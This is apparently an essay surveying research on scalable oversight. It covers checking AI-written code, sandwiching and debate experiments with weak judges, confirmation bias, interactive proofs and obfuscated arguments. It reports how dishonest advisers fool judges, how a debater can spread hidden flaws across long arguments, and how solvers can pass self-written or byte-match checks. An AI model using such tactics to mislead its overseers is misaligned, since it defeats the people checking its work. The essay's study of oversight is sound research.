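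This guarantee is useful, and someone who doesn't understand the program and could never have written it can still get it by running the tests and doing the division. But a failure rate of 0.1% may be too high. A service that handles a million requests a day could fail a thousand times daily, and lowering the bound to one in a million would take about three million passed tests.

The guarantee also covers only inputs drawn in the same way as the test inputs. Suppose a tester tries the faulty sorting function, which drops repeated numbers, on 3,000 lists of ten random numbers between one and a billion. The chance that even one list contains a repeat is less than 1 in 7,000, so the function will almost certainly pass every test. If a company then uses it to sort the ages of forty employees, some ages will almost certainly repeat and the result will be wrong. An attacker can also choose inputs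 that cause failures. If a program misbehaves only when it receives one secret 20-digit number, its failure rate on random inputs is negligible, but anyone who knows the number can make it fail every time.

The students in Wen and colleagues' study wrote new tests for each program, so the model could not have memorised the tests. But the tests covered a narrow, predictable range of simple inputs, and training had favoured programs that worked in that range. Even a large number of such tests would have revealed little about how the programs handled the complicated inputs the students avoided.

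Counting passed tests also requires someone who can recognise a correct output. This is easy for a sorting program, but to test a program that calculates how a bridge will bend in high wind, the tester needs the right answer from another source, such as measurements, a trusted older program or an expert's calculation. Without any of these, the tester can learn only whether the program crashes, however many times they run it.

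### What a clean review is worth

Suppose someone reviewing code has a 70% chance of catching each error, which is better than the averages in the early experiments. If a program contains ten errors and the chances of catching them are independent, the reviewer has about a 3% chance (0.7<sup>10</sup>) of catching all ten, and will miss three on average. To have a 95% chance of catching all ten, the reviewer would need about a 99.5% chance of catching each one.

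Real errors are not independent in this way. Some are obvious to everyone and some to nobody, and a reviewer who doesn't know a library will tend to miss every error that involves it. The reviewer may fix the easy errors quickly and reliably but have almost no chance of finding the rest, so a long list of corrections is weak evidence that the program is now sound.

Both kinds of check become less reliable as programs grow. A function that takes a single 32-bit number has about 4.3 billion possible inputs, which a computer running a million tests a second can try in a little over an hour. If the function takes two such numbers, the same computer would need more than half a million years to try every combination. Most real programs take far more input than that, so testing can cover only a sample of the possible inputs, and covering every case requires a formal proof.

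Programs are hard to check by reading because their parts affect one another. A program with 20 parts has 190 pairs of parts that could interact, and one with 200 parts has 19,900, about a hundred times as many. Programmers limit these interactions by dividing software into modules that communicate in a few agreed ways. This helps only as long as every module communicates as agreed, and somebody has to check that it does.

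### Reviewing AI-written code in 2025 and 2026

Research from these two years has mostly recorded how people review AI-written changes on real projects, without measuring what they miss. *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026) points out that such studies reveal little about how an individual reviewer assesses a change. They usually examine pull requests, which are proposed changes to a project's shared code that others can discuss before someone merges them.

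AI systems now do much of the work of reviewing code as well as writing it. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) reports on 33,596 pull requests written by AI agents, in a sample from popular open-source projects. Only about 13,000 had any recorded review. AI agents alone reviewed 59% of those, and people alone reviewed 10%. People may have checked more than the records show, since a project's maintainer can read a change without leaving a comment.

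Projects may have become more careful since AI agents first began to submit changes. Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026), in *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, found that in mid-2025 more than half of merged agent-written pull requests had received no human review. By early 2026 the share had fallen to about 14%, close to the share for changes written by people. But they found that some trends reverse under equally reasonable ways of counting. For example, agent-written changes receive more independent review than human-written ones if a developer's approval of a change they asked an agent to make counts as independent review, and less if it doesn't.

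In *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (2026), Zhong, Noei and colleagues examined 278,790 review conversations and found that human reviewers exchanged 11.8% more rounds of comments on AI-written code than on human-written code. The AI-written code may have more faults or be harder to understand, or reviewers may trust it less. In *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), Haider and Zimmermann sorted 19,450 comments on agent-written pull requests and found frequent concerns about correctness, testing and security, but also about documentation, style and structure, which a test would not settle.

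*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) gives the clearest picture of what happens when the volume of code rises. It followed 802 developers at one software firm from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the firm's chief technology officer told staff to use AI to double their output, measured in merged pull requests per engineer. The codebase grew to about 6.5 million lines, and by the end of the study AI was writing about 90% of new pull requests.

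The firm reached its target after ten months. The number of pull requests rose to 3.1 times its earlier level, but the number of human reviewers rose to only 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as many pull requests. The typical pull request also grew from 35 changed lines to 61. The share that received any human review fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a human reviewer's comment fell from 39% to 21%. As before, a human approved about half of all pull requests without commenting. The share reviewed automatically by AI rose from about 19% to 84%.

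Despite this, the signs of quality hardly changed. Developers did not undo a larger share of changes after merging them, and they were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. He and colleagues treat this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality. It is reassuring, but these measures count only faults that somebody noticed and acted on within a short time. They miss security holes that nobody has yet exploited and code that works now but will be hard to change later. If fewer people read the code, they may also notice fewer of its faults, which would keep the figures low, so the study can't distinguish good code from code with undetected errors.

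The firm was well suited to AI coding because it had unlimited tool budgets and many new code repositories. Its developers could presumably have written most of the changes themselves, given time. They reviewed less because there was more to review, so there can be too much code for people to check even when they are able to check each piece.

### Tests that come from the solver

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) warn in *Position*, a paper on how people work with AI coding agents, that tests no longer provide independent evidence when the AI system writes them along with the code. Having the system write the tests is a natural response to a shortage of reviewers, but the system can repeat its own misreading in them. Suppose a client wants a list of invoices with the oldest first, and the system misreads the request as newest first. It writes a function that puts the newest first and a test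 that expects the same order, so the test passes. To catch the mistake, a human now has to read the test as well as the code and compare both with the client's request. Wang and colleagues also found that AI agents' changes tend to be longer than the reference solutions on a standard benchmark, which adds to the reading.

Tests from the same source are still useful for catching slips, such as a later change that breaks a working feature. They are much less reliable when the solver has misunderstood the task or has been trained with rewards for passing tests. A client who can't read code can reduce the problem by supplying examples before work begins, such as three invoices and the order in which they should appear. Keeping some examples back until the end makes it harder for the solver to fit the program to them.

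Rebuilding a video game's source code from the finished game avoids much of this difficulty. Games usually reach players as machine code, which computers can run but people can barely read, and hobbyists try to write readable source code that produces it. They can check an attempt by compiling it, or translating it into machine code, and comparing the result with the original byte by byte. If every byte matches, the two games contain the same instructions and will behave the same way for every input. No one has to choose test cases or write a specification, because the original game replaces both. The comparison takes moments, and someone who can't program can do it just as well.

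Most clients are asking for a program that does not exist yet, so they have no original to compare it with. Even for games, the comparison confirms only that the two programs match. A solver could paste the original machine code into the source file as one long block of numbers, and the bytes would match perfectly. A person who opened that file would see at once that it was not a readable reconstruction, but it takes a programmer to judge whether a genuine reconstruction has sensible names and a structure others can work with.

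## Can a judge who cannot do the task tell right from wrong?

The programming experiments mostly tested people who could have written similar code themselves. Other experiments test checkers, usually called judges in this research, who could not do the task at all. Researchers need to know the right answers to score the judges, so they choose tasks that the judges cannot do but other people can. With AI help, judges do fairly well when they lack only information, and less well when they lack skill. Even with help, they often approve wrong answers.

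### Sandwiching

The usual method is *sandwiching*, which the AI safety researcher Ajeya Cotra proposed in 2021. The name refers to the AI model's ability, which lies between those of non-experts and experts. In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022), the non-experts lack some knowledge or skill that the task requires, but they can use the model. The model has most of what the task requires but does not reliably give correct answers. The experts take no part until the non-experts have finished, and then assess the result.

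In Cotra's example, people without medical training try to get sound medical advice from a language model trained on a great deal of medical research, along with outdated studies and amateur opinion. The non-experts may question the model freely, but they may not ask a doctor or consult the medical literature. Doctors then grade the advice, and if it is poor, the researchers change the method and try again. The goal is a method reliable enough that non-experts could use it on a new task at the first attempt, with no experts to correct them. Many studies simplify the design by using questions with known answers, or by hiding from the judge a text that contains the answer.

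Sandwiching is good at exposing methods that do not work. If laypeople with AI help can't tell good surgical advice from bad, there is little reason to trust the same method with advice beyond any surgeon's expertise. Success is weaker evidence that a method will work on tasks beyond every human, because the gap between a layperson and a surgeon may be much smaller than the gap between a surgeon and a future AI system. Sandwiching also misses mistakes that the experts share, since their answers are used to grade the results. Researchers have to choose questions with agreed answers, which leaves out work on which competent people disagree.

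### Questioning a single assistant

The simplest form of help is a model that comments on the work or answers the judge's questions. Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022), in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, trained a model to write critiques of summaries. Paid evaluators who saw its critiques found more flaws in about the same time. The largest increase was in minor flaws, but the number of serious flaws they found also rose. They also rated the summaries lower, which is an improvement only if the extra flaws were real.

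Bowman and colleagues ran the first small sandwiching experiment. Participants answered four-option multiple-choice questions, either from practice exams in specialised subjects or about a 5,000-word story. They had five minutes for each story question, although reading the story would normally take 15 to 30 minutes. They could chat with an AI model that often made mistakes.

| | Exam questions | Story questions |
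|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57% | 49% |
| Model alone, best result | 66% | 67% |
| People with the model | 75% | 77% |
| Experts (earlier estimates) | 90% | 94% |

People and the model together did better than either did alone, but clearly worse than experts. However, the participants saw the correct answer after each question, so they could learn when to trust the model. A supervisor of work beyond human ability would not get that feedback. The results also come from only eight people, after the researchers excluded the best performer from each of two groups of five. Those two had beaten the model without help, so they did not count as the non-experts the study required.

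The participants also became overconfident. On the exam questions, their average confidence rose from 54% without the model to 80% with it. The researchers combined the participants' answers by weighted vote. The combined answer had the maximum confidence of 99% on 84 of the 100 exam questions, and about a fifth of those 84 answers were wrong.

A later analysis of the same data suggests that the participants may not have judged the model's answers much. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, found that people were less likely to get an exam question right if they exchanged more than one message with the model. Participants could have got much of the benefit by answering the questions they knew and copying the model's answers to the rest. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a person knows 30% of the answers and knows which ones they are, while the model is right 60%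 of the time on any kind of question. That person would score 72% (0.30 + 0.70 × 0.60), more than the model alone, without assessing any of its answers.

The pattern does not prove that people used this strategy, because they may have just talked longer about harder questions. But if they did use it, the advantage will shrink as models improve, because people will have less information that the model lacks.

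### Debates about a hidden story

In a debate, two AI systems argue for opposing answers before a weaker judge, and each tries to expose the other's false claims. Researchers usually compare debate with *consultancy*, in which a single adviser argues for one answer. Experimenters assign the adviser the right answer half the time, so a judge who always trusts the adviser scores 50%, no better than guessing.

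*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) tested both methods with people playing the more capable AI. The 19 participants, 12 of them from New York University's debate team, served as debaters and as judges. The questions were about science fiction stories that the debaters could read but the judge could not. Debaters could show the judge short quotations, which the software marked as genuine.

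The judges chose the right answer in 84% of 154 human debates, having seen only 3.5% of the story on average. With a single human adviser, they were right in 74% of 96 sessions, and dishonest advisers fooled them 40% of the time. In about half of the sessions where an adviser led the judge to the wrong answer, the judge had failed to get decisive evidence from the adviser that an opposing debater would have had good reason to supply.

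When GPT-4 replaced the human speakers, debate lost its advantage. Judges scored 78% with debate and 80% with a single adviser. GPT-4 defended wrong answers so badly that judges did better when it argued for the wrong answer than when it argued for the right one.

Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, got better results from AI debaters on the same kind of question. They trained 30 human judges, kept the 21 who did best in a test phase, and collected 953 verdicts. The judges chose the right answer 60% of the time when they saw only the question and two possible answers, 78% with a single adviser, and 88% with a debate. Weaker AI models acting as judges scored 48%, 54% and 76% in the same three conditions.

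Khan and colleagues then made the speakers more persuasive, for instance by generating up to sixteen versions of an argument and keeping the one that another model rated most convincing. More persuasive debaters made the AI judges more accurate, because the debater with the right answer gained more from the extra skill than its opponent. More persuasive single advisers made the judges less accurate, and Wen and colleagues found something similar when they trained a model to persuade people about reading questions. If the debate result held more widely, supervision could improve as the supervised systems became more capable.

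However, the result depends on the verified quotations. Without them, as Khan and colleagues point out, a debater could invent a story in which the wrong answer was correct, and the judge could not find out. They also used models that training had inclined towards honesty, so it is unclear how debate would work with models that try to deceive.

### Missing information and missing skill

The hidden-story experiments test only judges who lack information, not judges who lack skill. Reading out the right clause may settle a dispute for a tenant who has not seen the lease, but a tenant who has the whole lease and knows no property law may read the clause several times without realising that no court would enforce it. The judges in the experiments could have answered the questions by reading the story, and in the study by Michael and colleagues they were often the same people as the debaters.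 Khan and colleagues acknowledge this limit, as do Michael and colleagues.

Someone supervising an AI mathematician would usually have the whole proof but not know whether it works. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, had weaker AI models judge stronger ones on a wide range of tasks, including mathematics, coding and logic. When the judge could see everything, debate did not consistently beat having the judge answer alone, according to Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*.

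Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, investigated when help works in this situation. A stronger model wrote a program or solved a puzzle from ARC-AGI-2, a test in which the solver must work out a rule from example grids and apply it to a new grid. A critic running on the same model then agreed or disagreed with the answer. A weaker model saw the whole task, the answer and the arguments, and judged whether the answer was correct. Some judges were much worse at the tasks than the stronger model. In one pairing, the stronger model could solve 62.5% of the puzzles and the judge only 12.5%.

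The critic improved the judge's verdicts in three of the five pairings of models and made no difference in the other two. Where it helped, it cut the rate of false approvals by 7.3 to 10 percentage points, compared with when the judge saw only the solver's defence of its own answer, and the judge rejected correct answers about as often as before. Nearly all of the benefit came from a single critique rather than from further rounds of argument.

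Elasky and colleagues explain the split by saying that debate needs a critic that is better than the judge at recognising wrong answers, and a judge that tests the critic's claims. Neither condition held where debate failed. In one of those pairings, the judge did its own checking in 67% to 82% of its correct verdicts without a critic, but in only 16% to 31% with one. It tended to summarise what the critic had said instead. Five pairings are too few to establish this explanation, as the researchers say, but it is plausible, and a developer could test it before relying on a judge.

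The same experiments also give evidence on whether checking is easier than solving. The stronger models each solved 60% to 74% of their tasks and judged 76% to 91% of answers correctly, whereas approving every answer would have scored about the same as the solve rate. But the stronger models also checked better than they solved in the two pairings where debate failed. In those pairings, the judge could already check answers as well as the critic could, so the critic didn't help.

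The largest recent trial with human judges falls between the two kinds of weakness. Carro and colleagues asked 507 non-experts about ten scientific and technological topics, such as the history of supersonic airliners. About half began with a false general belief about their topic. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated in turns of at most 100 words, with no hidden text to quote from. Judges' accuracy rose from 41% to 58% after they read a debate. Accuracy went from 51% to 49% with a single adviser, a change that could easily be due to chance. Combining several judges' verdicts after a debate, weighted by confidence, gave 65% accuracy.

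The 16-point rise is less encouraging than it looks. The judges chose between two answers, so a group that starts at 41% would rise to about 50% if its members guessed the second time, and 58% is not far above that. It is also unclear whether the trial measured a lack of knowledge or weak reasoning. Someone who doesn't know that supersonic airliners ever carried passengers is missing a fact, but may be able to reason well about it.

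AI judges had mixed results on the same debates. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 85% to 90%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85% to 79% (possibly by chance). The accuracy of Gemma 3 4B, a small open model, fell from 72% to 48%, so debate can make a weak judge less accurate.

### Confirmation bias

The judges in a debate know that one of the two speakers is wrong. A person supervising a capable AI system will more often know the system's answer and that its answers are usually right. That makes confirmation bias more likely, which is the tendency to look for and believe whatever supports an existing opinion. Recchia and colleagues ran two studies of judges in this position.

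In one study, 192 people each answered four two-option questions, on contract law, evidence law, medicine and Lojban, an artificial language. On their own they scored 55%. They then questioned an AI model that they knew was right most of the time. The researchers had chosen the questions so that the model answered exactly three of the four correctly. After questioning it, the participants scored 71%, less than the 75% they would have scored by copying the model every time.

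Each of the 192 participants faced one question that the model had got wrong. Only 72 participants reached the right answer, and the other 120, or 62%, failed to reject the model's mistake. In 20 of the 72 successes, the judge contributed little because the model switched to the right answer and argued for it. Many of the other successes came from catching the model in a contradiction, which would not work with a model that is wrong but consistent. Participants who had read AI-written arguments for both answers before they started did better when the model was wrong, but not reliably better overall.

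The other study gave judges far more time and information. Recchia and colleagues paid 106 freelancers to answer 48 questions each on similar subjects. The freelancers saw GPT-4's answer and explanation, which were right 75% of the time, and then spent about 20 minutes per question on web research. Half also received an AI-written list of points to look into. Those with the list scored 73% and those without it scored 74%, so again the judges did no better than someone who copied GPT-4's answers.

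Their own research made participants more confident in GPT-4's answer even when it was wrong. A bonus of $15 for each correct answer, offered to the last 39 participants, did not prevent this. Recchia and colleagues suspect that people confirmed some part of the explanation and took that as support for the conclusion. In one question, participants had to choose the better Lojban translation of "At the funeral, I could do nothing but cry" from two options that differed only in the word for crying. Someone who looked up the Lojban for "funeral" and found that GPT-4 had translated it correctly would have learned nothing about which option was right.

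Ten more people used web search alone, without seeing GPT-4's answers, and scored 73% on average. Two of them scored 90% and 88%, higher than any of the 106 people who had AI help. The group is too small to show that the help did harm, but its scores show that a careful non-expert could have found most of the answers. The people who saw GPT-4's answers apparently did not look in the right places.

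Debate can help people who begin with a strong opinion. Rahman and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, asked people with either mainstream or sceptical views on COVID-19 to judge factual claims about it. Their accuracy rose from 63% to 70% over 448 debates, but fell from 61% to 60% over 448 sessions with a single adviser.

But this adviser, like those in the earlier debate experiments, had to argue for the wrong answer half the time. An AI system in ordinary use chooses its own answer and is usually right, so simply trusting it is a much harder baseline to beat. In 2025, Recchia and colleagues knew of no published test in which any such method had beaten that baseline with human judges and an up-to-date model.

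### Splitting a hard judgement into easier ones

Osano argues that AI is most tempting to use on tasks without an easy, bounded check, where judging takes about as much competence as doing the work. The experiments broadly fit this. Judges of the hidden-story debates could rely on software to confirm every quotation, and judges of the grid puzzles could compare a proposed rule with the examples. The people who judged GPT-4's legal and medical answers had no comparable check, and they did worst at rejecting mistakes. But the studies differ in many other ways, so the comparison is only suggestive.

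The standard reply is that AI assistance can make checking easier by breaking a hard judgement into easier ones. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) describes one such proposal, iterated amplification, which answers a hard question by combining answers to easier subquestions. A good critic does something similar by pointing to a single flaw for the judge to confirm. Some participants in Bowman and colleagues' experiment devised their own way of splitting up a question. They asked the model about each option as a separate true-or-false question, restarting the conversation each time so that one answer would not influence the next.

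The reply works only if somebody chooses the right pieces. Recchia and colleagues tried to do this by giving half of their freelancers a list of points. Experts thought only about 40% of the points were likely to help a non-expert's research, and the list did not improve the verdicts. A better model might write a better list, but the judge would still have to recognise that it was good.

Combining the pieces can also take skill. A non-expert might confirm that a contract contains a certain clause, that a statute mentions such clauses, and that a court once struck one down, and still not know whether this clause is valid. People are also poor at noticing when they don't understand something. Osano cites research in which students' confidence that they had understood technical material correlated only weakly with how well they had understood it. Elasky and colleagues hope that debate can turn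 a vague judgement, such as whether an experiment is well designed, into specific objections that a judge can assess, but they tested only tasks with exact answers.

### How many wrong answers get through

A judge who makes many mistakes can still be a useful filter. Khan and colleagues' human judges chose the wrong answer in 12% of debates between two answers. Suppose a judge who errs at this rate on both right and wrong answers reviews 1,000 answers from a solver that is right 95% of the time. The judge would approve 6 of the 50 wrong answers and reject 114 of the 950 right ones. Of the approved answers, 0.7% would be wrong, compared with 5% before the review.

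The judges who questioned a usually reliable model were much worse at filtering out wrong answers. After 29 minutes of questioning per person, Recchia and colleagues' 192 participants accepted 62% of the model's wrong answers and about 82% of its right ones. About 20% of the answers they accepted were therefore wrong, only slightly less than the 25% of all the model's answers that were wrong.

Discarding uncertain verdicts can help. When Khan and colleagues kept only verdicts with at least 75% confidence, they lost about a third of the questions, and accuracy on the rest was 94%. But in Carro and colleagues' trial, judges reported a confidence of at least 85 out of 100 in only 28% of their verdicts after a debate, and a quarter of those verdicts were wrong. Confident verdicts are more reliable on some tasks than on others, and the people relying on them may not know which kind of task they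 have. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) found no documented case of a leading AI company using these oversight methods in production.

Oversight appears to get harder as the gap in ability between the judge and the system grows. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) measured this gap with Elo ratings, the rating system used in chess. A player rated 400 points below an opponent should win about one game in eleven. The researchers had AI models of different strengths play four games in which one side tries to oversee the other. From the results, they estimated how often a chain of supervision, in which each model that comes to be trusted then supervises a stronger one, would succeed across a 400-point gap. The estimate was 52% for debate, 14% for Mafia (a game of hidden identities),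 10% for a game about code with hidden backdoors, and 9% for a war game. The rates were lower still for stronger systems.

Debate again did best, but its lead may be partly due to the questions used. According to Recchia and colleagues, the judges in Engels and colleagues' debates did better when they were more capable, and no worse when the debaters were more capable. But the questions stayed equally difficult, so the more capable judges may already have known more of the answers. Khan and colleagues' finding about persuasive debaters has the same limit, since the stories got no harder as the debaters improved. People will want to use stronger AI systems mainly on harder questions, where the judge knows less to begin with.

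## How can a weak checker be sure of a stronger solver's answer?

For some problems, a checker can make the chance of approving a wrong answer as small as they like, however capable or deceptive the solver is. The checker needs to carry out simple steps correctly and make random choices that the solver can't predict, but doesn't need to understand how the solver found the answer.

### Checking a matrix product

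A matrix is a table of numbers. Multiplying two matrices means pairing each row of the first with each column of the second, multiplying the matching entries and adding the results. Let *A* have the rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and *B* the rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). The top left entry of the product is 1 × 5 + 2 × 7 = 19, and the whole product has the rows (19, 22) and (43, 50). Suppose a solver gets the last entry wrong and claims the product is *C*, with the rows (19, 22) and (43, 51).

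In 1977 the computer scientist Rūsiņš Freivalds published a test that can expose such an error without multiplying *A* by *B*. The checker picks a random vector *r*, a list of zeros and ones, and multiplies both sides of the claim *AB* = *C* by it. If *r* is (1, 1), multiplying *B* by *r* gives (11, 15), and multiplying *A* by that gives (41, 93). Multiplying *C* by *r* gives (41, 94), so *C* is wrong. If *r* is (1, 0), both sides come to (19, 43), and the checker misses the error because the zero cancels the column containing the error. Of the two remaining vectors, (0, 1) exposes the error and (0, 0) misses it.

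A random vector of 0s and 1s exposes any wrong product at least half the time. If *C* has a wrong entry in some row and column, each vector with a 0 in the position for that column can be paired with the vector that has a 1 there and is otherwise identical. In the row with the wrong entry, switching from one vector to the other changes the difference between the two sides by the size of the error. The difference can't be zero for both vectors, so at least one vector in each pair exposes the error.

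For large matrices, checking a product takes much less work than computing it. In the University of Washington course notes *CSE525*, each round of the check multiplies a matrix by a vector three times. For 1,000-by-1,000 matrices, that is about 3 million multiplications of single numbers. Twenty rounds take about 60 million, while multiplying the matrices the ordinary way takes a billion. A wrong product has at most a 1 in 2<sup>20</sup> chance of passing all twenty rounds, or just under one in a million.

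This guarantee is much stronger than the one from passing random tests of a program, which covers only inputs drawn in the same way as the tests. The probability comes entirely from the checker's own random choices, so it applies to every wrong product, including one designed to deceive. Even if Wentworth's solver, which keeps trying until something passes, submits a thousand different wrong products, the chance that any of them gets through is still below one in a thousand. But the checker has to choose the vectors after seeing the answer, because a solver that knew the checker would use (1, 0) could put any numbers in the second column undetected.

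### Answers that come with evidence

Freivalds' test needs only the solver's answer. For many other problems, the solver can make checking easy by adding a certificate, such as the factors 83 and 97 for the claim that 8,051 is not prime. Every problem in NP has certificates like this for its "yes" answers.

Some programs produce a certificate with every answer, whether it is "yes" or "no". Suppose the Dean from the dormitory example now wants to house all four hundred students in two buildings, with no incompatible pair in the same one. If this can be done, the program outputs the two groups, and the checker confirms that no pair on the Dean's list shares a building. If it cannot, the program outputs a ring with an odd number of students, each incompatible with the students on either side. Neighbours in the ring would have to live in different buildings, so the buildings would alternate around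 it, but with an odd number of students the last would share a building with the first, who is also a neighbour. The checker only has to count the students and find each neighbouring pair on the list.

The checker doesn't need to trust or understand the program. If a bug makes the program output a bad certificate, the checker will reject the answer.

Other questions have no known certificate of this kind. For example, nobody knows a short way to prove exactly how many acceptable selections of a hundred students there are. A checker can make more progress on such questions by asking the solver for more than a single document.

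### Questioning an untrusted solver

Suppose a solver tells a colour-blind checker that two balls are different colours, though they look identical to the checker. The checker holds the balls behind their back, tosses a coin to decide whether to swap them, then shows them and asks whether they have changed places. If the colours differ, the solver can always tell, but if they are the same, the solver can only guess, and has less than one chance in a million of guessing right twenty times in a row. After twenty correct answers, the checker can be almost certain that the colours differ without being able to see the difference.

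Computer scientists call this kind of exchange an interactive proof. According to Thaler's *A Crash Course on Fast Interactive Proofs*, an honest solver must be able to convince the checker of a correct answer, and the checker must catch a lying solver with high probability, even one with unlimited computing power. *Lecture Notes 22*, from a Boston University course, dates the idea to the mid-1980s. In 1987 Goldreich, Micali and Wigderson found an interactive proof that two networks of dots and lines are different, meaning that no rearrangement of one gives the other. The checker secretly picks one of the networks, rearranges it and asks the solver which one it picked.

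Interactive proofs exist for every problem in PSPACE. This is the class of yes-or-no questions that a computer can answer, however long it takes, using memory bounded by a fixed polynomial in the length of the question. PSPACE contains all of NP, because a computer can try every possible solution in turn and reuse the same memory. It also contains questions such as whether the first player can force a win in a game of Go with a limited number of turns.

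The main technique lets a checker confirm a total that they could never add up themselves. For example, take the rule "at least one of *x* and *y* is 1", where *x* and *y* are each 0 or 1. The formula *x* + *y* − *xy* equals 1 when the rule holds and 0 when it doesn't, so adding up its values for all four combinations gives the number of combinations that satisfy the rule, which is 3. Suppose the solver claims that the number is 4.

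1. The checker asks for a formula in *x* alone that gives the total over both values of *y*. The correct formula is *x* + 1, but its values at 0 and 1 add up to 3. To support the claim of 4, the solver has to send a different one, such as 2*x* + 1.
2. The checker picks a random number for *x* from a large range, say 5. The solver's formula gives 11 and the correct one gives 6, so the solver now has to defend a new false claim.
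3. The checker asks for a formula in *y* alone, with *x* fixed at 5. The solver's formula must add up to 11, so it is wrong again.
4. The checker picks a random number for *y*, works out *x* + *y* − *xy* directly, and compares the result with the solver's formula.

Both of the solver's formulas describe straight lines, and two different straight lines cross at most once. A lie goes undetected in a round only if the checker happens to pick the crossing point, which is very unlikely when it picks from a large range. A rule with thirty conditions has over a billion combinations, but the checker needs only thirty rounds.

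These proofs always leave the checker some chance of error, but Goldreich (2008), in *Probabilistic Proof Systems*, explains that this chance has an explicit bound and that repetition lowers it. The work required of an honest solver is a more serious drawback. *On Doubly-Efficient Interactive Proof Systems* points out that the original constructions require so much computation from the solver that they have limited practical use.

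This method faces another obstacle when people judge the individual steps. The checker had to calculate *x* + *y* − *xy* at *x* = 5, although 5 is neither true nor false. This is possible with a formula, but a lawyer's opinion on whether a clause is fair has no value at 5. *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (Guan, Kalai and colleagues, 2026) treats human judgement as a black box, which answers questions without revealing how. The classical PSPACE result does not carry over to calculations that use a black box, and other researchers have proved that no efficient method can check all such calculations.

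### Debate as a proof system

A debate between two solvers gets around this obstacle because each solver can help the judge check the other. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed training AI systems this way in *AI safety via debate* (2018), based on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". They proved that if both sides play optimally, a judge limited to polynomial time can get the right answer to any question in PSPACE. Unlike the classical result, theirs still holds when the judge is a black box.

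Their example of counting primes shows how a debate narrows a dispute. There are six primes below 16 (2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13). Suppose a solver called Alice claims there are seven.

- Alice has to split the total between the two halves of the range, and claims four below 8 and three from 8 to 15. The other solver, Bob, objects to the three.
- Alice splits that range again, claiming one prime from 8 to 11 and two from 12 to 15. Bob objects to the two.
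- Alice claims one prime among 12 and 13 and one among 14 and 15. Bob objects to the second of these.
- Alice says that 15 is prime. The judge sees that it is 3 × 5, and Bob wins.

The judge only has to check that Alice's figures add up and to test whether one number is prime. For the primes below 2<sup>100</sup>, a number with 31 digits, the dispute would end after a hundred splits. If Alice had given the correct total, every claim Bob objected to would have been true, and Alice would have won.

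A dispute about a computer program can be narrowed in the same way. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI reviewer that claims a function returns the wrong value for a certain input. The AI that wrote the code traces the calculation, and the reviewer disputes one step that relies on a software library. The first AI cites the library's documentation, and the reviewer replies that the company runs a different version of the library. A person can look up the version without reading the rest of the program.

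Irving and colleagues also ran a small experiment in which the judge was an image classifier that was given only six pixels of a handwritten digit. It identified 59.4% of the digits when the pixels were chosen at random. When two programs took turns choosing the pixels, one defending the right digit and the other a wrong one, the right digit won 88.9% of the time. Like the hidden-story debates, this experiment tested only a judge that lacked information.

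The theorem assumes debaters with unlimited computing power. To expose Alice, Bob has to know which half of the range contains the false count, and finding that out may take as much work as counting the primes. Real AI systems have limited computing power, so a debater can know that an answer is wrong without being able to find the mistake.

### Long arguments with a hidden flaw

Suppose Alice claims that a certain 617-digit number is prime, when it is the product of two large primes. She argues that it has no factor below some number *X* and none above *X* except itself. Bob can tell that her conclusion is false, because quick tests can show that a number isn't prime without finding its factors. But to say which half of the argument is false, he would have to find a factor, and that may be too hard for both debaters. If Bob keeps picking a half at random and Alice keeps splitting it, the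 dispute will almost certainly end at a true claim.

In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano (2020) call this the obfuscated argument problem. They didn't expect the prime example to cause trouble, since Bob could also explain why the quick test is reliable. But they found that people could build similar arguments for all the physics questions they were using in debates, including one about icebergs and one about a ball on a string.

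Barnes and Christiano also describe a general recipe for a dishonest debater. The debater makes many relevant-sounding claims, each of which would probably be true if the debater's answer were right and has about an even chance of being true if the answer is wrong. If the answer is wrong and the claims are independent, the probability that ten of them are all true is only about one in a thousand. The debater can then use the false claims to support a false conclusion, without knowing which claims are false.

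The honest debater can only say that there must be a mistake somewhere, but a dishonest debater can say the same about an honest argument that is long and complicated. The two cases look much the same to the judge, and checking a few steps will usually reveal nothing. If one step in a 1,000-step argument is wrong, a judge who checks twenty steps at random has a 2% chance of finding it.

Barnes and Christiano concluded that a judge can safely trust an argument only if it is short enough to search for a single flaw, or robust enough to stay correct unless it has many flaws. If an argument of 1,000 steps fails only when at least 100 are wrong, checking twenty at random will catch an error in a failed argument about 88% of the time. Without robustness, debate between solvers with realistic limits can in theory handle only roughly the problems that have certificates, rather than all of PSPACE.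 Barnes later suggested that obfuscated arguments may be possible only in certain circumstances that a judge could learn to recognise, because the dishonest debater has to spread the possible error over many steps.

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023) proposes one way to address the problem. It shows that, under its debate rules, the debater who defends the right answer has the advantage even with limited computing time. But Brown-Cohen and colleagues explain that the debaters must write out the complete argument in steps that a human could judge. For a large program, that would mean documenting how every piece works in enough detail to answer any plausible objection in advance.

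### Betting on where the flaw is

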